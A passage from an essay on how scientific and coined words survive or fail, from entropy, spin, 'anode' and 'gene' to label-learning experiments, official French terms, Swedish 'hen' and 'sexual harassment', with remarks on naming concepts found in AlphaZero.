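where H is the heat actually present in the body, which he understood as the energy of its moving particles, and Z is the disgregation. The left side is the change in entropy, so entropy is the sum of a part that depends on temperature and a part that depends on how the particles are arranged.

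Disgregation disappeared from physics even though it had good prospects. *Clausius' Disgregation* (Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti, 2015) quotes the historian Martin Klein's view that Clausius saw it as more fundamental than entropy. The chemist August Horstmann based much of his work on it, and the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs defended the ideas behind it. But Clausius himself removed it from the 1879 edition of his book, according to *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020).

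Pellegrino and colleagues think it fell out of use because nobody could measure it and it belonged to a picture of molecules that physicists later replaced. They also mention another scholar's suggestion that it led Clausius to a wrong result about specific heats, the amounts of heat needed to warm substances by one degree.

Disgregation also had an equation, but that did not keep the term in use. In a reversible change, disgregation rises in proportion to the work done by heat divided by the temperature. This work includes work done inside the body against the forces between particles, which no instrument could measure. Physicists could measure entropy, the sum of Clausius's two parts, but could not measure either part separately, and only the name "entropy" survived.

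Clausius also split a body's energy into the heat present in it and its internal work, and physicists again kept only the total. James Clerk Maxwell, a leading British physicist of the time, joked that we know how much energy enters and leaves a body, but only Clausius, Rankine and company know "what disguise it assumes when in the privacy of bodies".

### Two opposite meanings of "entropy"

The Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait misunderstood the word despite its Greek root. In an 1868 textbook, he used "entropy" to mean the energy still available for doing work. He took the word to mean a capacity for transformation, which a system loses as it runs down. The entropy of the universe therefore tends to zero in his book, rather than to a maximum as in Clausius's paper.

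Maxwell followed Tait's use of "entropy" in his 1871 textbook, and Clausius complained the next year. By 1875, after reading Gibbs, Maxwell had corrected the book and admitted that he had introduced great confusion. The Cambridge chemist George Liveing was still avoiding the word in 1885 because he feared his students had learned it from Maxwell's earlier version.

The equation helped to end this confusion, though it had not prevented it. Available energy is measured in joules and Clausius's entropy in joules per kelvin, so Clausius and Tait were plainly using the same word for different quantities. If Clausius had defined entropy only as a "degree of dispersion", readers would have found it much harder to tell whether Tait was using the word differently or disagreeing about the facts.

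A correction of a different kind came from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who connected entropy with the number of ways, W, in which a body's particles can be arranged without any visible difference. In modern notation,

S = k ln W,

where k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This looks nothing like dQ/T, but the two formulas give the same numbers. Let 6.02 × 10²³ molecules of an ideal gas expand slowly to twice their volume at 300 kelvin. The gas absorbs about 1,729 joules, and 1,729/300 = 5.76 joules per kelvin. By Boltzmann's method, every molecule now has twice as much room, so W is multiplied by 2 once for each molecule. The entropy therefore rises by 6.02 × 10²³ × k × ln 2, which is also 5.76. Because the numbers agree, physicists could treat Boltzmann's account as an explanation of Clausius's quantity and keep the name. Clausius showed no interest in it, according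 to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography.

### Did von Neumann suggest the word to Shannon?

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used "entropy" for a measure of how uncertain a message is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the possible messages, each with probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47, because the result is easier to guess. If there are W equally likely possibilities, the formula reduces to log₂ W, which is Boltzmann's expression apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm. Shannon's borrowing thus rested on shared mathematics. A coin toss has no dQ and no temperature, so nobody can check its entropy with a thermometer.

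According to a popular story, the mathematician John von Neumann told Shannon to call his measure entropy, partly because the formula already had that name in physics and partly because "no one knows what entropy really is", which would give Shannon the advantage in any debate. Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine published the story in *Scientific American* in 1971, in a passage reproduced on the web page *no one knows entropy*. Tribus had heard it from Shannon ten years earlier.

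Shannon later denied that the word "entropy" came from von Neumann. In a taped interview with Price (1984), an engineer, he said he was "quite sure that it did not happen". Price pointed out that Shannon had already used the word in a 1945 report on cryptography, where he compared his measure with statistical mechanics. Price did not believe that Shannon and von Neumann were in contact that year.

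Shannon used the word "entropy" in the report three years before his famous paper, but he could have discussed it with von Neumann earlier still. According to a note Shannon supplied for the interview, he obtained his first results with this formula in 1940–41 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor. His denial is also slightly weaker evidence because Price had laid out the case against the story before Shannon answered. Still, Shannon's recorded denial is better evidence than someone else's account of a conversation ten years earlier. The story is probably false or embellished, and is too doubtful to repeat as fact.

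### An electron that could not be a spinning ball

Atoms emit light at particular wavelengths, called spectral lines, and a magnetic field splits each line into several. In the early 1920s, physicists could not explain some of these patterns by assuming that electrons only orbited the nucleus. In December 1924 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed that the electron has another property, which can take only two values. He called it a "classically non-describable two-valuedness", according to *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"* (2007), and offered no picture of what it was.

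In 1925 Ralph Kronig suggested that the electron rotates, but Pauli's reaction discouraged him. Later that year George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two students of Paul Ehrenfest in Leiden, had the same idea independently. They gave the electron an angular momentum, or quantity of rotation, of ħ/2 and a magnetic strength of eħ/2m, where ħ is the basic constant of quantum theory, e is the electron's charge and m is its mass. *Uma breve história do spin* (2025) notes that this magnetic strength is twice what classical theory predicts for a charge with that angular momentum.

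The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz saw a worse problem. A solid ball of mass m and radius r whose equator moves at speed v has an angular momentum of (2/5)mrv. Setting this equal to ħ/2 gives

v = 5ħ/(4mr).

Using the classical estimate of the electron's radius, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the surface of a spinning electron would move at about 5 × 10¹⁰ metres per second, about 170 times the speed of light. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit wanted to withdraw their paper, but Ehrenfest had already submitted it, according to *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010).

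The theory also predicted that certain spectral lines would split twice as far as they did. In 1926 Llewellyn Thomas found that the calculation had left out an effect of relativity on the orbiting electron, and including it removed the extra factor of two. This convinced Einstein and Pauli, according to *Spin* (2008). Nobody found a comparable answer to Lorentz's objection. Physicists stopped picturing the electron as a rotating ball but kept the numbers, and in 1928 the English physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that yields both the ħ/2 and the doubled magnetism without that picture.

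They could do this because experiments could detect the property without relying on the picture. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field and saw it split in two. In quantum theory, an angular momentum of ℓ units can point in 2ℓ + 1 ways relative to the field. For an orbiting electron ℓ is a whole number, so the beam should split into an odd number of parts. Two parts require ℓ = ½, the value for spin. Stern and Gerlach had measured the effect of spin three years before anyone proposed spin, although physicists recognised this only later, as *The Stern-Gerlach Experiment and the Electron Spin* (2018) describes.

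Physicists used "spin" for whatever produced the measured effects, so Lorentz's calculation showed only that they were wrong to picture it as a small rotating ball. If the word had strictly meant that rotation, the calculation would have shown that electrons have no spin. By the end of the 1920s physicists were also using the word for protons, and they explained two forms of hydrogen gas by whether the spins of the two protons in a molecule point the same way.

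Pauli's phrase was more accurate than "spin", but it was too long to catch on and mainly described what the property was not. "Spin" is also more accurate than it seems, because the electron's spin is real angular momentum. Reversing the spins of many electrons in an iron rod makes the whole rod turn slightly. Students still have to learn which part of the everyday meaning doesn't apply.

### "Anode", "oxygen" and "gene"

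Michael Faraday tried to avoid such trouble from the start. In the early 1830s he was using electricity to split liquids such as water into their components. Others called the conductors at either end "poles", which suggested that they attracted the components. Faraday thought they did not. He even expected the idea of an electric current to "soon pass away". On 24 April 1834 he wrote to William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar with a talent for coining words, to ask for names that did not depend on any theory of electricity.

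Faraday imagined the liquid lined up with the electric currents that were thought to run round the earth and make it magnetic. One surface of the liquid would then face east and the other west, whatever electricity turned out to be. He considered "eastode" and "westode", but knew no scholar would accept them. Whewell proposed "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for a way up and a way down, like the paths of the rising and setting sun. Faraday wrote to him on 3 May 1834 that everyone he showed "anode" to at first thought it meant "no way", so he had switched to "dexiode" and "skaiode". Whewell stood by his own terms and added "anion", "cation" and "ion" for the substances that travel to the conductors. Faraday met with "hot objections", but people dropped them when he mentioned Whewell's name, and the matter was settled by the time of his letter of 15 May 1834.

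In a passage reproduced in *The fundamental laws of electrolytic conduction*, Faraday wrote that names based on a hypothesis did harm by "contracting and limiting the habitual views" of scientists. Because he avoided such names, nobody had to rename the anode when physicists later found that the current in a wire consists of electrons moving in the opposite direction to the one they had assumed.

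Whewell had predicted that everyone would accept the new words within a fortnight. More than 30 years later, "ion" was still much less common than "electrode", and Faraday had expected to use it little. It became indispensable only when chemists concluded that a salt separates into charged particles as soon as it dissolves, even without a current. The two men's discarded words include "zetode", "zetocathode", "anastecheon" and "stechion", which Whewell proposed again that December. Several of these had the same meaning as the terms that survived, so they must have failed for a reason other than meaning, such as being hard to say.

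The word "oxygen" contains a false theory. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier formed it in the 1770s from the Greek for "acid-maker" because he thought that all acids contained oxygen. Around 1810 Humphry Davy showed that hydrochloric acid has none. Chemists kept the word because they could collect the gas, weigh it and recognise it by the way it makes a glowing splint burst into flame. German chemists still use *Sauerstoff*, "acid stuff", although the mistake is plain to every German speaker. Joseph Priestley called the same gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. His name also picked out the right gas and contained a false theory, but chemists stopped using it. They also stopped using the word "phlogiston", as nobody could isolate the substance.

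The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen shared Faraday's caution. In 1909 he shortened "pangene", a term for supposed particles of heredity, to "gene", and wanted the new word free of any hypothesis about what genes were. Breeding experiments gave it a definite use. When Gregor Mendel crossed peas in the 19th century, the second generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. That is almost exactly three to one, as we would expect if each plant has two copies of some factor and a single "round" copy is enough to make the seed round. Biologists could therefore study genes for decades while wrongly suspecting that they were made of protein, then accept that they are made of DNA. Charles Darwin's term "gemmules", for particles supposed to travel from all over the body to the reproductive organs, disappeared along with his theory.

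Breeding ratios have not settled what counts as one gene. Biologists disagree about this, having since found stretches of DNA that overlap, yield several products or never lead to a protein.

### What fixes a word's reference, and what doesn't

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how people can talk about a thing without knowing its nature. On their account, speakers used "water" for whatever substance was in their rivers and wells, so the word referred to H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. The account fits "oxygen" well, because chemists had jars of it. Nobody can collect a sample of entropy or spin, so scientists had to use an equation and an experiment to establish what those words referred to.

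This explains how scientists could keep talking about the same thing while their theories changed, but not why some words survived and others didn't. "Caloric" was the name for heat when scientists thought it was an indestructible fluid. They could measure it, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot used it to derive a theorem about engines that is still correct. Physicists could have kept the word for whatever their instruments were measuring, as chemists kept "oxygen", but they said "heat" instead. Clausius's "ergal" also had a precise mathematical meaning, but physicists adopted "potential energy" instead. A word with a definite meaning can still disappear because people prefer another one. We can't estimate how often new scientific words survive from these examples, because they are a few well-known cases and failed terms leave fewer traces.

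For a concept vector, the closest thing to dQ/T is the score **v·z**. Researchers could define "concept 37" as whatever makes this score high and revise their description of it freely. But the score applies only to one layer of one network, whereas dQ/T applies to ice, steam and iron alike. If AlphaZero were retrained from scratch, researchers would need a new vector and could not assume that it detected the same thing. Prototypes could serve as samples, like the jars of oxygen, but a handful of chess positions may have many things in common, and the name could refer to any of them. It would help to have several methods that could disagree, such as the teachability test with student networks and a check of whether a vector from a second network picks out the same positions. If the methods agreed, people could use the name with some confidence before anyone could explain the concept. If they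 didn't, the concept would, like disgregation, have an equation but no independent way to measure it.

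## Does having a word make a concept easier to learn?

Physicists used the word "spin" for years before they could explain it, so a name can help a community work on something it doesn't yet understand. The proposals for new words also assume that a name helps each person learn or use the concept. Psychologists have tested this with invented creatures, shades of colour and numbers. Their experiments bear on an old debate. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten describe it as a debate over whether words attach to categories people already have or learning words helps to create those categories.

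### Two kinds of alien

In *Language is not Just for Talking* (2007), Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked American students to imagine exploring a planet where they should approach some aliens and avoid others. One kind of alien had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. On each trial, students saw an explorer next to an alien and pressed a key to move the explorer towards it or away. They then heard a bell if they were right or a buzzer if they were wrong. Each student completed 144 trials with the same 16 aliens.

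Some students also saw a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", after the bell or buzzer. By then they had answered and could work out which kind of alien it was. If they had moved towards it and heard the buzzer, for example, it was one to avoid. The word added no information, and students who weren't shown a word saw the aliens for just as long.

A second experiment, with 75 students, compared written words, spoken words, no words, and a cue without language, in which the alien moved up or down to show where on the planet it lived. Both groups with words learned faster, while the group that saw the aliens move did no better than the group with no cue. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, reports a partial η² of 0.07 for the effect on learning speed. Partial η² is the variation due to the effect divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained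 variation, and 0.07 is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect.

A redundant word can still make the task easier. After a mistake, students without words had to work out the kind of alien from the key they had pressed, while the word identified it directly. The researchers also told the students with words that earlier visitors had found it useful to name the two kinds, which suggests that the kinds are worth telling apart. The moving aliens gave similar help without speeding up learning, so such help probably isn't the whole explanation.

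### Do labels help in later experiments?

Kaicher repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults aged 22 to 78, using the same pictures and nonsense words. Accuracy rose with practice, but no faster with labels than without. The two groups with labels averaged 1.5 percentage points more correct answers than the two without. People who heard the labels did best, scoring 8.5 points higher than people who read them, who did worst. This is unexpected if having a label is what matters. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, also report failing to replicate the key result.

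Kaicher's 2025 write-up treats each person's nine block scores as if they came from nine different people, which makes the 8.5-point gap between groups look too certain. The gap's standard error could be up to three times the reported 2.0 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The same shortcut could hide a real difference in learning speed, because it counts lasting differences between people as noise. But the groups improved at such similar rates that, by a rough estimate, a corrected test would still find no significant difference.

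Other experiments do find faster learning. In Mertens and Colunga (2024), *Labels aid in the more difficult of two category learning tasks*, 96 students sorted aliens by the stripes in their single eye. Half had to sort by the angle of the stripes and half by their spacing. Hearing a label ("gowachi" or "havnori") after each answer sped up learning in the angle group but made no clear difference in the spacing group, whose task was easier. The main analysis left out 35 students who were not reliably better than chance by the end, including half of the angle group. Excluding people from a study of learning because they didn't learn is risky, although Mertens and Colunga found the same pattern when they excluded only 16.

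Mertens, Colunga and Kim (2025), in *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, again found that labels sped up learning to sort by angle, this time with 41 students. Althaus (2020), in *When do labels facilitate category learning in adults?*, found a comparable benefit at three levels of difficulty when 128 people sorted similar stripes, so labels may help with easier tasks too.

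"Faster" in these studies means that accuracy rose more steeply. People with labels weren't significantly more accurate overall in either of the two studies with striped eyes, and in the 2025 study they weren't significantly ahead in any single block. Mertens and colleagues note that learners without labels usually catch up. This head start might matter to a grandmaster who has only four examples of a concept, but it would matter much less to someone who could practise for a month.

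### Words that suit the category

In 2015, Lupyan and Daniel Casasanto tested nonsense words whose sound suits the category, such as "crelch" for pointy aliens. *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination* (Scott, Foley and Bozic, 2025) reports that these words helped people sort aliens as much as real words like "pointy" did. People who learned "crelch" for the smooth aliens didn't get this benefit, and neither did people without labels. But the experiment had no neutral words, so we can't tell how much suitable words helped and how much unsuitable ones hurt.

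Scott and colleagues added neutral words in an online experiment with 100 adults. Dark, round aliens were called "glulge" for some learners and "stoise" for others, while light, spiky ones were called "skysk" or "phrav". Every alien in the 180 training trials was new, so people couldn't succeed by memorising individuals, as they could with the 16 aliens in the 2007 study. Labels didn't significantly raise overall accuracy during training, but people given labels answered correctly faster. Accuracy rose more steeply with the suitable words than with the neutral ones.

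The participants then had to decide which of two new aliens was the same kind as a third. Those who had learned labels were more accurate, but some of them heard the third alien's label at the start of each trial, which gave away its category. Because the overall comparison includes these people, it doesn't show that knowing a name helps people tell the kinds apart when nobody says the name.

"Crelch" probably works as a small description, because its sound suggests what to look for. This helps if whoever coined the word understands the concept. If researchers have misunderstood a machine's concept, a suggestive name could lead learners to the same mistake. McDermott objected to calling a program "UNDERSTAND" for this reason.

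Words for a concept's parts may help learners more than a word for the concept itself. Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, found that people learn a category more easily when its features are easy to name. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports an advantage of 1.06 standard deviations for adults, a large effect, and 0.57 for children aged four to six, a medium one. Both papers propose that names let learners form and test compact hypotheses, such as "the red ones". Features that are easy to name may also be more familiar, so familiarity may explain part of the advantage.

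Teaching people names for the parts of a concept doesn't always help them learn it. A 2016 conference paper listed in Fotiadis (2017) found that labels for shapes had no effect on a task where the category depends on a combination of features. Still, chess players already have words for parts of AlphaZero's plans, such as "pin" and "sacrifice", and these may help them learn a new concept more than a new name for the whole would.

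### Two names for one colour

A name might also change how easily people tell things apart. In *Newly trained lexical categories produce lateralized categorical perception of color*, Zhou and colleagues (2010) taught people separate new names for shades that shared an ordinary colour word, such as two shades of blue. When participants then searched for a patch whose colour differed from the others, they found it faster on the right side of their view than on the left. Signals from the right go first to the left half of the brain, which processes most language. A control group had the same experience with the colours and the task but didn't learn new categories, and showed no such difference.

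The control group rules out familiarity with the colours as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the categories, because the trained group learned both. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2011), in *Is there a lateralized category effect for color?*, could not reproduce the right-side advantage for ordinary colour words. They didn't repeat the training with new names, but their result casts doubt on the measure Zhou and colleagues used.

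Mertens and colleagues offer a better comparison, because all of their students learned the same categories and only half heard labels. Between rounds of learning, the students judged whether two aliens were identical. Their accuracy on pairs with different stripe angles was:

| | Aliens of different kinds | Aliens of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 80% | 76% |
| Without labels | 78.8% | 78.6% |

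Students with labels noticed differences between the two kinds more often than differences within a kind, while students without labels noticed both about equally. Most of the gap comes from the students with labels missing more differences within a kind. But these averages include a round before the students heard any labels, and the gap didn't change significantly from round to round, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

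### Matching quantities without number words

Number words offer a test outside the laboratory. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, confirmed this by asking people to describe sets of spools of thread. When the sets were getting smaller, Pirahã speakers used a word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six spools.

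The researchers then laid out some spools and asked people to put down the same number of balloons. People were nearly always right when they could see the spools and place the balloons alongside them. They made many more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first, or dropped them one at a time into a can. Frank and colleagues concluded that people without number words can understand what it means for two sets to match exactly, but need the words to remember an exact quantity or compare it across time and space.

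Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed the first half of this conclusion in 2012. The Pirahã they tested could not reliably match more than three objects, even with the objects in view. Everett and Madora suggested that people in the 2008 study had done better because their village had received some lessons in number words.

The evidence that words help with memory is stronger, because it doesn't depend only on the Pirahã. In another study from 2012, Frank and colleagues had English speakers do similar tasks while repeating speech aloud, which prevented them from counting silently. The English speakers made errors much like those of the Pirahã. They certainly had the concept of an exact number, so their errors came from losing a way to keep track of one.

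Number words belong to a counting system, though, and a person who knows "seven" also knows how to reach it from "six". A word coined for one chess idea comes with no such procedure, so it may help memory much less.

### When a label gets in the way

Labels can also slow learning down. Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011), in *Words can slow down category learning*, found that labels hurt performance when people had to sort objects by texture or brightness. When shape and hue could both identify the category, labels led people to attend to shape. English speakers have learned thousands of object names, and most of those names depend on shape, so a new name may make them expect shape to matter.

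*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* (2020) describes a computer model that produces both results. In the model, a label makes some kinds of category seem more likely before the learner has seen much evidence. This speeds up learning if the expectation fits the category and slows it down otherwise. If people learn like this, a name could hinder learning most when a machine's concept is least like a human one, which is also when advocates of new words most want to coin one. Nobody has tested this with machine concepts.

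Using a familiar name may also make people forget details. Lupyan reports in *Some Past and Present Projects* that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder to remember whether you have seen that particular chair before. He suggests that the name makes the memory more like a typical chair. Blanco and Gureckis questioned this in *Does category labeling lead to forgetting?* (2013) because earlier studies had compared naming an object with saying whether you liked it, and judging whether you like an object may take more thought than naming it. With better-matched tasks, they found no special harm from naming.

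### What a name adds to good examples

A learner can learn a category from examples and feedback without having a name for it. Levenson and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for telling harmless from cancerous breast tissue in microscope photographs. After about two weeks, the birds were right around 85% of the time, and they did nearly as well on new photographs. In a harder task with suspicious masses on X-rays, they memorised the training pictures without learning to classify new ones.

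If people already have good examples, know which ones belong together and get feedback, a name seems to give them a small early advantage at most, and some experiments found none. A name is more likely to help them remember the concept later, especially when they can't look back at the examples. None of the experiments shows that a name can replace the examples.

A shared name may also make people agree more. In *Verbal labels promote representational alignment even in the absence of communication*, Suffill and Lupyan had people sort unfamiliar shapes by similarity. People who had first seen the shapes with labels sorted them more similarly to one another than people who had seen them without labels, though none had talked to each other. This would be useful for a shared vocabulary, but people can agree with each other and still be wrong about the machine's concept.

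### The same lessons with and without names

None of these experiments used concepts extracted from a machine, and the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without names for them. An experiment could fill this gap by giving all the chess players the same positions, solutions and study time, but giving only some of them names for the concepts.

Every player should see the positions already sorted by concept. Otherwise the names would also show which positions belong together, and any benefit might come from that information. After each solution, one group would see a meaningless but pronounceable name, and another would see a coloured border instead, much as the 2007 study used moving aliens in place of words. A third group would see only the sorted positions. If the border helped as much as the name, the benefit would not be specific to language.

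Each player could also learn some concepts with names and others without, with each concept named for half the players. This would prevent a few strong players or easy concepts from deciding the result. Researchers should decide in advance when to show the name, because the order may matter. Michael Ramscar and colleagues reported in 2010 that people learn better when they see an object before its name than after it. When Wonnacott and co-authors repeated the study in 2024, only one of two tests matched the original result, and the effects were smaller.

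The final test should not display the names or borders. It should include new positions that use the concept, positions that use other concepts, and near misses, where AlphaZero's usual plan fails because of one small change. Players would choose a move and say which concept, if any, applied. They could point to a set of examples instead of giving a name, so the groups without names would not be at a disadvantage. Near misses would show whether a name makes players overlook important differences.

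Players should take one test immediately and another at least a week later, because a name may help people remember a concept more than it helps them learn it. Maier and Abdel Rahman (2024) write in *Transient and Long‐Term Linguistic Influences on Visual Perception* that it remains unclear whether language affects perception only while people are using it or also through lasting changes in memory.

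The study would have to be much larger than the one with grandmasters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. If players solve 47% of puzzles without names, as the grandmasters did after their training, and names raise this to 57%, n is about 390. That means 33 players solving 12 puzzles in each condition, and probably more, because answers from the same player or about the same concept are not fully independent. The grandmaster study had only 51 or 52 answers in each phase.

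Afterwards, pairs of players could discuss new positions and try to agree on a move, with only some pairs having names for the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues want words mainly for communication, so a name might be useful even if it didn't help a player studying alone.

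## Can a missing word be supplied on purpose?

Coining a word is easy, but the word fills a gap only if other people use it. Governments have issued thousands of official words, often to replace English ones, and linguists have counted how many caught on. Campaigners and humorists have coined words too, but usually no one has counted how many of theirs caught on.

### Official French in Quebec and France

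Quebec's language charter of 1977 made French the normal language of work and business. A public body, the Office québécois de la langue française, decides which French terms are official. According to *La terminologie de référence au service de la langue française au Québec* (Saint, 2013), the office created 229 new terms between 2010 and 2013 and catalogued more than 13,700 others. Researchers have checked only a small fraction of these terms to see whether people use them.

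Jean Quirion, a Canadian terminology researcher, devised a standard measure of uptake, the extent to which speakers actually use a coined word. A term's score is

(uses of the term) / (uses of all terms for the same concept).

The protocol in Quirion's *Methodology for the design of a standard research protocol for measuring terminology* (2003) scores a term by its share of all uses of the competing terms for a concept. If the texts contain the official *annonce publicitaire* (advertisement) 60 times, *publicité* 15 times and the English word 5 times, the official term scores 60/80 = 0.75. The texts come from institutions, on the theory that their language shapes everyone else's.

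Saint applied the measure to 15 computer equipment concepts. She searched 14,686 words from the Quebec versions of international computer companies' websites in May 2013 and found ten of them. For six of the ten, including *souris* (mouse) and *écran tactile* (touchscreen), the companies used only the official term. For two others, they used only unofficial French terms. Overall, the official terms scored 0.77 and the English ones close to zero.

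The result is impressive, but three words, those for "screen", "mouse" and "monitor", account for 160 of the 206 uses of official terms. *Numériseur* (scanner) got its perfect score from a single use. Saint also left out product names such as "Arc Touch Mouse". Counting the 30 that were not registered trademarks would lower the score for *souris* from 1 to 0.64 and the overall score to about 0.70. More importantly, companies are under legal pressure to use official terms, so their websites are weak evidence of what their customers say at home.

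France also publishes official terms, but the Toubon Law of 1994 requires them mainly in government documents. Berthele (2015), in *Googling Toubon*, searched Google's collection of French books from 1950 to 2008 for 801 pairs of English and official French terms from two government brochures, on sport and telecommunications. In 447 pairs, or 56%, the official French term never appeared. Some of these terms were too new or specialised to be likely to appear, and in 350 of the 447 pairs the English term was missing too.

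Some official terms did very well. By the end of the period, *logiciel* was about 125 times as common as "software". But "scanner" was about 175 times as common as *numériseur*, which had a perfect score in Quebec. Berthele compared each pair's use before and after the French term became official and found no lasting effect overall. The success of *logiciel* is therefore not evidence that official approval works, because any policy would look good if we chose only its successes.

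The choice of word matters too. France's official word for spamming was *arrosage*, which already meant watering. Quebec's *pourriel* combines *courriel* (email) with *poubelle* (bin) and has no other meaning. *Linguistic Preservation in the Digital Age* (Zubková and Lazar, 2025) reports a survey of 68 French-speaking computing students, who often preferred the English terms but had accepted *télécharger* (download) and *pare-feu* (firewall). It also describes a 2017 thesis by a different researcher named Kim, which found that short terms and terms with only one meaning did better. Surprisingly, in France, terms whose parts explained their meaning did worse than terms that were harder to work out.

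Attitudes probably account for some of the difference between Quebec and France. Zsombok's (2020) thesis on official French found that people in Quebec were more inclined to support language rules and saw official terms as a success, while French social media users saw them as a failure. People in Quebec live beside a powerful English-speaking majority, whereas in France English is a prestigious foreign language.

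French speakers already understood what software and scanners were, and most already used English words for them. Official French terms therefore had to replace those words. A term for a concept that only machines have would not have to replace an existing word, but people would have to learn the concept as well as the term.

### Icelandic computers and Hebrew dictionaries

Icelandic language planners often make new words out of old ones. In the 1960s the scholar Sigurður Nordal formed *tölva* (computer) from *tala* (number) and *völva* (prophetess), and Icelanders use it every day. They also call a telephone *sími*, an old word for a thread. Although Icelanders are unusually fond of such home-made words, they don't adopt all of them. They never took to *flatbaka* ("flat pie") for pizza, which they call *pítsa*.

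Reviving Hebrew as a spoken language required far more new words, because for centuries people had used it for prayer, scholarship and letters, but hardly anyone had spoken it at home. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who led the revival in the late 19th century, coined *milon* for "dictionary", to replace a phrase meaning "book of words", and *glida* for "ice cream". Both are ordinary words today, but Hebrew speakers call a tomato *agvaniya* rather than his *badura*.

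Hebrew had an advantage over official French because children learned the new words from parents and teachers as part of their first language. Adults at work are harder to persuade. Hebrew has an official word for an axle, *seren*, but Israeli mechanics borrowed "back axle" from English, apparently treating it as a single word, and call the front axle a "front *beck-aks*". These examples show that planned words can succeed, but nobody seems to have calculated how often they do in Icelandic or Hebrew.

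### Half a century of "hen"

Swedish uses *han* for "he" and *hon* for "she". In a 1966 newspaper column, Rolf Dunås suggested a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, modelled on Finnish *hän*, which means both "he" and "she". The linguist Hans Karlgren suggested it again in 1994. It became established only in the early 2010s, and the Swedish Academy added it to its word list in 2015, according to Lindqvist, Sendén Gustafsson and Bäck (2016).

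*Hen* had the same form when it failed in 1966 as when it later succeeded, so its form cannot explain the difference. In the meantime, more people had begun to question whether everyone has to be called "he" or "she", and in 2012 a children's book that used *hen* throughout set off a national argument. Most Swedes disliked the word that year, but by 2014 opinion had moved significantly in its favour. Use also rose, though less than approval did.

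Three large surveys in 2015, 2018 and 2021, with 4,987 people in all, each found that men were more negative about *hen* than other people were. Lindqvist and colleagues found that younger people liked it more than older people did. Surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do, especially with a word that signals political views. As a check, researchers could use Quirion's method to count uses of *hen* against *han eller hon* ("he or she") and the other ways of referring to someone whose gender is unknown.

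Speakers also use *hen* in two ways. It can refer to anyone, as in a sentence about what a pilot should do when ill, or specifically to a person who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Renström, Lindqvist and Sendén (2022), in *The multiple meanings of the gender-inclusive pronoun hen*, report that 2,145 people slightly preferred the specific use. In another study, 297 people judged the general use more favourably, but judged *hen* more negatively than "he" and "she" in both uses. Counting *hen* as one successful word therefore combines two uses that people accept to different degrees.

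The Swedish pronoun *hen* is mainly a convenience when it refers to someone of unspecified gender, since Swedes could already say "he or she". When it refers to a nonbinary person, a listener who has never heard of such an identity has to learn what it is, and will learn very little about it from the pronoun alone.

The same idea has had less success in English. In the 1880s the American Charles Converse promoted "thon", from "that one", although English speakers had used "they" for a single unknown person since the Middle Ages. A major American dictionary included "thon" in 1934, but the next edition left it out because hardly anyone used it. *Hen* is also in a dictionary, but that does not guarantee it will survive.

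### How "sexual harassment" got its name

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker made the best-known argument that a missing word can do harm. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she retells the story of Carmita Wood from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She asked for a transfer, did not get one and resigned in 1974. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, wrote that her reasons were personal, and lost her claim.

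Wood asked for help from Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley's students had already compared their experiences and discovered that all of them had left or lost a job because of a man's behaviour. A group of women then met to plan a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but wanted a term that covered both subtle and blatant behaviour, and settled on "sexual harassment". Mary Rowe, an administrator at MIT, seems to have used the phrase slightly earlier.

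Fricker calls Wood's situation a hermeneutical injustice. Society had no shared way of understanding what had happened to her, partly because women had little influence on its shared ideas. The professor may not have understood his behaviour properly either, but Wood was the one who suffered from the lack of a shared understanding.

The philosopher Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that people who lack power may fully understand their own experience even when the rest of society does not. This seems at least partly true of Wood. She knew exactly what the professor had done, that it was wrong, and that it had driven her out. But she lacked a category that the official reading her form would recognise. She may also not have known that the same thing was happening to many other women, which she could not have worked out from her own case alone.

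The women learned the concept before they named it. They compared examples, noticed what they had in common, and rejected names that were too narrow. The grandmasters studied prototypes in a similar way, but the women could discuss the pattern and already knew what each case had been like. The name then let them pass the concept on to people who had not been there.

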